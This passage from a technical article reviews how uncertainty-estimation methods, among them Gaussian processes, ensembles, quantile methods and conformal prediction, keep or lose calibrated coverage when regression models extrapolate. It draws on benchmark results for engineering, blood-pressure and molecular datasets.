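The yacht experiment is one of seven that Lawal and colleagues ran. Each dataset has a variable along which an engineer might plausibly go beyond the existing measurements.

| Dataset | Target | Training data | Hard-shift test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older |
| Energy | A building's heating load | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
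| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Residuary resistance | Froude number up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots |
| Jet engines | Remaining useful life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

In the first five datasets, every hard-shift input is outside the training range. In the last two, the inputs mostly overlap the training inputs, but their relation to the target has changed. The engines have a new kind of fault, and winter conditions and ageing have altered the air-quality sensor's response.

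The two milder levels are no shift and soft shift. With no shift, the test data are a random 30% of the data from the training region. With soft shift, an example's chance of going into the training set falls as the shift variable rises, from 82% one standard deviation below the average to 18% one standard deviation above, so the training and test data cover the same range in different proportions.

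The benchmark compares 12 methods from five families:

- The Bayesian methods are a Gaussian process, a network with an independent distribution over every weight, and dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and uses the spread of the results.
- The ensemble consists of five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a noise variance.
- NGBoost uses decision trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation.
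- The three quantile methods predict the ends of the 95% interval directly, using a random forest, boosted trees (trees fitted one after another to correct earlier errors) or a network.
- The four conformal methods adjust another model's intervals using held-out errors.

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method using only data from the training region, as an engineer would have to. They compared candidate settings by Winkler score, which is the width of the 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, so lower is better. The table gives the average coverage over the seven datasets. The worst group is the subset of the soft-shift test data with the lowest coverage, such as one band of ages or temperatures. The last column gives the average interval width under hard shift as a share of the target's range.

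| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
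| Quantile boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformal, fixed width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal, quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Conformal, weighted | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

The weighted conformal method gives no interval for some inputs, and its figures include only the inputs for which it gives one. The other 11 methods always give an interval, and their coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 under hard shift. Their average coverage was 0.46 on the five datasets with inputs outside the training range and 0.81 on the other two.

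Coverage fell most where errors grew most. Between no shift and hard shift, the typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data, 5.6-fold on Energy and 14-fold on Naval. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, error growth and coverage loss had a rank correlation of 0.74. But even the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift covered only 40% to 55% of the true values, because their intervals did not widen as the errors grew.

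A statistical test showed no systematic difference between the methods' Winkler scores under hard shift, but seven datasets are too few to detect a moderate difference. The methods' ranking also changed with the kind of shift. The Gaussian process methods had the highest average coverage under hard shift but the lowest on air quality, at 0.71 to 0.72.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the scale of the error bars from held-out errors, and its coverage guarantee does not require the model to be correct. Suppose there are 99 held-out calibration examples. For each one, divide the size of the error by the predicted standard deviation, and let q be the 95th smallest of these 99 ratios. The interval for a new input is then

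μ(x) ± q σ(x)

The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means all orderings of the 100 examples are equally likely. The new example's ratio is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case the true value is inside the interval.

For a Gaussian prediction, the usual multiplier is 1.96, so q/1.96 plays the same role as the scale factor s. However, s² is the average squared ratio, while q depends on the ratio at a single rank. The fixed-width method replaces the ratio with the size of the error alone. The quantile version instead uses how far the true value falls outside a predicted band, and moves both ends of the band by the same amount.

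Exchangeability fails under hard shift because a yacht at a Froude number of 0.45 is not interchangeable with the slower yachts in the calibration set. The value of q is therefore right only for the slower yachts.

Lawal and colleagues did not test ordinary variance scaling, but the conformal Gaussian process is close to it. Compared with the plain Gaussian process, it raised average hard-shift coverage from 0.70 to 0.75 and average width from 0.56 to 0.67. It raised coverage on Energy from 0.48 to 0.72 but lowered it on Naval from 0.80 to 0.54. The conformal version also used only 80% of the training examples to fit its model, so the rescaling may not explain the whole difference.

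### Why tuning did not transfer

Lawal and colleagues tested whether tuning helps in new regions by comparing each tuned model with the same model at its default settings. They did this for eight methods, seven datasets and five random seeds, giving 280 cases at each level of shift. They then correlated the improvement on validation data from the training region with the improvement on the test data.

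| | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two improvements | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Share of cases where tuning helped | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Under hard shift, the size of a setting's improvement in validation score told us almost nothing about whether it would help. Tuning often had a large effect, but it could be good or bad. The clearest example is the choice of kernel for the Gaussian process. The default was the squared-exponential kernel, and the alternatives were two Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. On Naval, a Matérn kernel scored best on the validation data in all five runs. The table gives the hard-shift coverage.

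| | Default kernel | Kernel chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Naval, conformal Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Energy, Gaussian process | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Energy, conformal Gaussian process | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The intervals on Naval had perfect coverage because they were, on average, twice as wide as the target's whole range, which made them useless in practice. The kernel determines how quickly the variance grows beyond the data, and validation examples from the training region provide little evidence about that growth. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels when a model will have to extrapolate.

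The tree-based methods failed because their intervals did not shift with the true values. On Energy, the quantile forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. Its intervals contained 2% of the true values. Conformal calibration raised the coverage of tree-based intervals to at most 4%, because it moved the interval ends by an amount that suited the familiar buildings.

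Under hard shift, the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets, but they were too narrow, with coverage of only 0.60. Multiplying them all by a larger factor might recover much of the missing coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted in the training region would do this, but it probably would not. The ensemble already covered 96% of the true values there, so the fitted factor would be close to 1 and would barely widen the hard-shift intervals.

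### Weighting and abstaining

Weighted conformal prediction allows for a change in the inputs by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input is

w(x) = (density of the new inputs at x) / (density of the training inputs at x)

The multiplier q must now be large enough that 95% of the total weight belongs to ratios no larger than q. The total includes the new input's own weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats its ratio as infinite. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, no finite q is large enough, so the interval is infinite and the method abstains. With 99 calibration examples of weight 1, this happens when the new input's weight exceeds 5.2.

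The 95% guarantee still holds if the weights are exact and the training data have some density wherever the new inputs lie. Beyond the training range, the density of the training inputs is zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice the weights are estimates, which Lawal and colleagues obtained from a classifier trained to tell the new inputs from the training inputs.

On the five datasets with inputs outside the training range, the method abstained on 98% of the hard-shift test points. Abstaining is reasonable here, because the calibration errors all come from outside the new region and any finite interval would depend on an untested assumption about that region. The Gaussian process gave finite intervals on Naval, but they were twice as wide as the target's range and hardly more informative than abstaining. When the method abstains, someone else has to handle those points with a conservative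 default, an expert's judgement or a new measurement.

The method also abstains when it has too few relevant calibration examples. Under soft shift, it gave no interval for 76% of the yacht test points, where the weighted calibration set was equivalent to only about 7 equally weighted examples. On the four datasets where the set was equivalent to more than 120, the method abstained on at most 1% of points. Abstentions rose slightly, from 26% to 28%, when exact weights replaced estimated ones.

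On concrete, it answered 3% of the hard-shift points, about eight in each run, and its intervals covered only 67% of those. Weighting also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and target. For the jet engines, it answered 63% of the points and covered 97% of those, and for the air-quality sensor it answered 32% and covered 95%, but the theory gives no reason to expect such high coverage.

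### One factor on five sets of patients

Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) directly tested scaling the whole variance in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*. They trained networks to estimate blood pressure from a light sensor on the skin, using recordings from surgical patients. They fitted one scale factor to held-out recordings from the same source, then tested it on more recordings from that source and on four outside datasets.

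They used two kinds of ensemble, each with five networks. In one, the predictive variance was only the disagreement between the networks. In the other, each network also predicted a noise variance. The table gives results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two standard readings. The ratio is the average error divided by the predicted standard deviation before scaling. The scores are Winkler scores for intervals of two standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

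| Test data | Disagreement only, ratio | Score before | Score after | With noise variance, ratio | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 4.0 | 329 | 96 | 1.1 | 89 | 77 |
| BCG | 2.6 | 279 | 122 | 1.0 | 92 | 79 |
| Sensors | 3.1 | 412 | 143 | 1.3 | 165 | 134 |
| UCI | 3.2 | 444 | 156 | 1.2 | 173 | 142 |
| PPGBP | 0.7 | 126 | 574 | 1.0 | 131 | 113 |

Scaling improved nine of the ten scores. The exception was PPGBP, a set of 2.1-second recordings from people with cardiovascular disease. The networks' predictions varied far more on these recordings than on the others, with a standard deviation of 25 mmHg compared with 3 mmHg on the original source, but their errors were only about 40% larger. The scores imply a scale factor of about 5.7, which suited the familiar recordings but raised the standard deviation on PPGBP from 25 to 144 mmHg. The intervals became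 about 570 mmHg wide, for people whose average systolic pressure was 128 mmHg.

When the predicted variance included a noise variance, the ratio of error to predicted standard deviation stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 on all five datasets, so one scaling factor worked for all of them. Much of the predicted variance was noise variance, which changed little between datasets. Even after scaling, this ensemble still did worse on most of the outside data than on data from the original source, because its errors were larger.

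### Recalibration that made extrapolation worse

A more flexible correction can do more harm than a single factor. Isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that never slopes downwards and converts predicted variance into expected squared error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) applied it to ensembles of ten networks that predict the energies of molecules. The paper compared ensembles trained only on 5,000 accurate quantum-mechanical energies with ensembles first trained on 50,000 energies that took less computation.

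They tested two kinds of new region. The first was molecules the networks had never seen. For the second, they sorted each molecule's possible arrangements of atoms by energy, trained on the lower half and tested on those above the 55th percentile. The table gives the calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. It compares the average predicted variance with the average squared error in 15 groups of predictions and divides the difference by the variance.

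| Test arrangements | Accurate data only, before | After | Cheaper data first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar molecules, low energies | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| New molecules | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Familiar molecules, higher energies | 1.64 | 6.42 | 2.97 | 8.11 |

The correction worked on familiar data, had mixed effects on new molecules, and made the variance much worse at higher energies. If all 15 groups were overconfident, a calibration error of 1.64 means the squared errors were about 2.6 times the predicted variance, and a calibration error of 6.42 means they were about 7.4 times the predicted variance.

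Tolloso and colleagues explain that their curve is constant beyond the largest variance in the validation data. It therefore lowers every larger variance to a fixed ceiling, even though the errors at higher energies were larger than any in the validation set. A similar ceiling probably limited the harm in the blood-pressure tests, where isotonic regression raised the PPGBP score only from 126 to 168, while the single factor raised it to 574.

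A single scaling factor would not have fixed the higher-energy predictions either. On familiar data, the uncorrected variance was close to the squared error, so the fitted factor would have been near 1.

### Disagreement between formulas

In symbolic regression, where a program searches for a formula that fits the data, scaled disagreement has worked much better. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) used a language model to propose formulas and kept up to 24 of the best. They measured the spread of these formulas' predictions at each input and applied conformal prediction to it, using held-out data from the training range. They aimed for 90% coverage and tested the method on 109 problems, each with a separate test set beyond the training range.

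Fixed-width conformal intervals covered 90% of the true values within the training range but only 63% beyond it. Intervals scaled by disagreement also covered 90% within the range, and 96% beyond it. The number of problems with at least 88% coverage beyond the range rose from 58 to 100. Coverage beyond the range also rose, from 37% to 76%, with formulas from an older search method that uses no language model.

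Weighting the formulas by an approximate marginal likelihood gave almost all the weight to one formula on a typical problem, which left little disagreement to measure. Cham and colleagues therefore flattened the weights until about eight formulas contributed.

The conditions were also favourable because the targets came from formulas of a kind the search can write down, so one of the candidates was often close to the truth. Patients' blood pressure follows no such formula. The blood-pressure ensemble also multiplied the disagreement among its members by one fitted factor, and its intervals on PPGBP became too wide to be useful.

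### Holding out whole units

Held-out data should be as separate from the training data as the inputs the model will be used on. The jet-engine data contain many measurements from each engine over its life. Lawal and colleagues normally put whole engines into the calibration set. In another experiment, they chose individual rows at random, so the same engine could contribute to both training and calibration. They tested both versions on new engines with the familiar kind of fault.

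| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random rows | Worst group, whole engines | Worst group, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed width | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Conformal, quantile trees | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Conformal, weighted | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The model predicts engines in its training data more accurately than new ones, so calibrating on random rows gave errors that were too small. The intervals were 10–30% narrower and looked better until the model was tested on new engines. A scale factor s² fitted to random rows would be too small for the same reason.

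The number of units also limits how much we can learn from the held-out data. The blood-pressure calibration set had 16,200 recordings from only 45 people. If errors on one person's recordings tend to be alike, the fitted factor depends more on those 45 people than on the number of recordings.

### Holding out whole regions

Models that score about equally well on randomly held-out data can differ greatly in a region missing from the training data. Ober and Rasmussen tuned several versions of the Bayesian last layer by validation likelihood, then tested them on random splits and on the gap splits of Foong and colleagues. The table gives the LPD for networks with two hidden layers on two of the datasets.

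| Model | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.70 | −61 | −0.82 | −6.6 |
| Two-step last layer | 6.65 | −42 | −0.71 | −5.9 |
| Features trained by marginal likelihood, with a weight penalty | 8.58 | −12,295 | −0.69 | −95.8 |
| Features trained by marginal likelihood, with a prior on the noise variance | 7.96 | −2.3 | −0.54 | −3.9 |

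Of the last two models, the one with the weight penalty did better on Naval's random splits. In the gaps, its average LPD was −12,295, which corresponds to errors of about 157 predicted standard deviations. That LPD has a standard error of 7,478, so a few gaps probably account for most of it. The model's predictions in the gaps were more accurate than the ordinary network's, so the low LPD came from predicted variances that were too small.

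Ober and Rasmussen found that models with untuned settings still generally did worse, both in the gaps and on the random splits. A gap has training data on both sides, which may explain why tuning carried over better to gaps than to the hard shifts tested by Lawal and colleagues.

To tune α for new regions, a modeller can build the missing regions into the procedure:

1. Divide the inputs into regions, either along the variable on which the model will have to extrapolate or by grouping similar inputs into clusters.
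2. Train the network without one region, and record its errors and the affine cost there for a range of values of α.
3. Repeat this for each region in turn.
4. Choose the α with the highest LPD, averaged over all the left-out regions.

This requires one training run for each region. The final network, trained on all the data, will also have different features from the networks used for tuning, so the chosen α is only approximately right for it.

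The evidence about α depends on the number of regions, because errors within a region tend to be alike. If each region supplies one independent Gaussian error with the same scale, an estimate of α = 25 from five regions is compatible with any true value from about 10 to 150. With 50 distinct regions to leave out, which most datasets don't have, the range narrows to about 18 to 39.

### What one region can tell about another

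Tuning on held-out data from just beyond the training region can calibrate the variance at about that distance, but can leave it far too small much further out. Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² for inputs up to 1 and continues beyond that as the straight line 2x − 1. At a distance d beyond 1, its error is d², while its model standard deviation grows in proportion to d. Tuning the standard deviation to match the error of 0.25 at a held-out point with d = 0.5 sets it to 0.5d. The error is then two standard deviations at d = 1 and ten at d = 5.

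A held-out region is useful evidence only if it differs from the training data in the same way as the region where the model will be used. In the experiments of Tolloso and colleagues, the uncorrected variance was about as well calibrated on new molecules as on familiar ones, but far too small at higher energies. A modeller who held out only whole molecules would have concluded that the variance held up in new regions. Similarly, the kernel choice that helped the Gaussian process on Energy hurt it on Naval.

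Labelled measurements from the new region avoid this problem, and a badly scaled variance can still help choose them. At higher energies, the predicted variance of the molecular ensembles was too small, but it ranked the errors better than it did on familiar data. Tolloso and colleagues took 2,500 higher-energy arrangements, labelled the 500 with the largest predicted variance and continued training. For ensembles first trained on data that was easier to produce, the error on other higher-energy arrangements was then about 2.4 meV per atom lower than after labelling 500 at random. Before the new data, their error was about 59 meV per atom.
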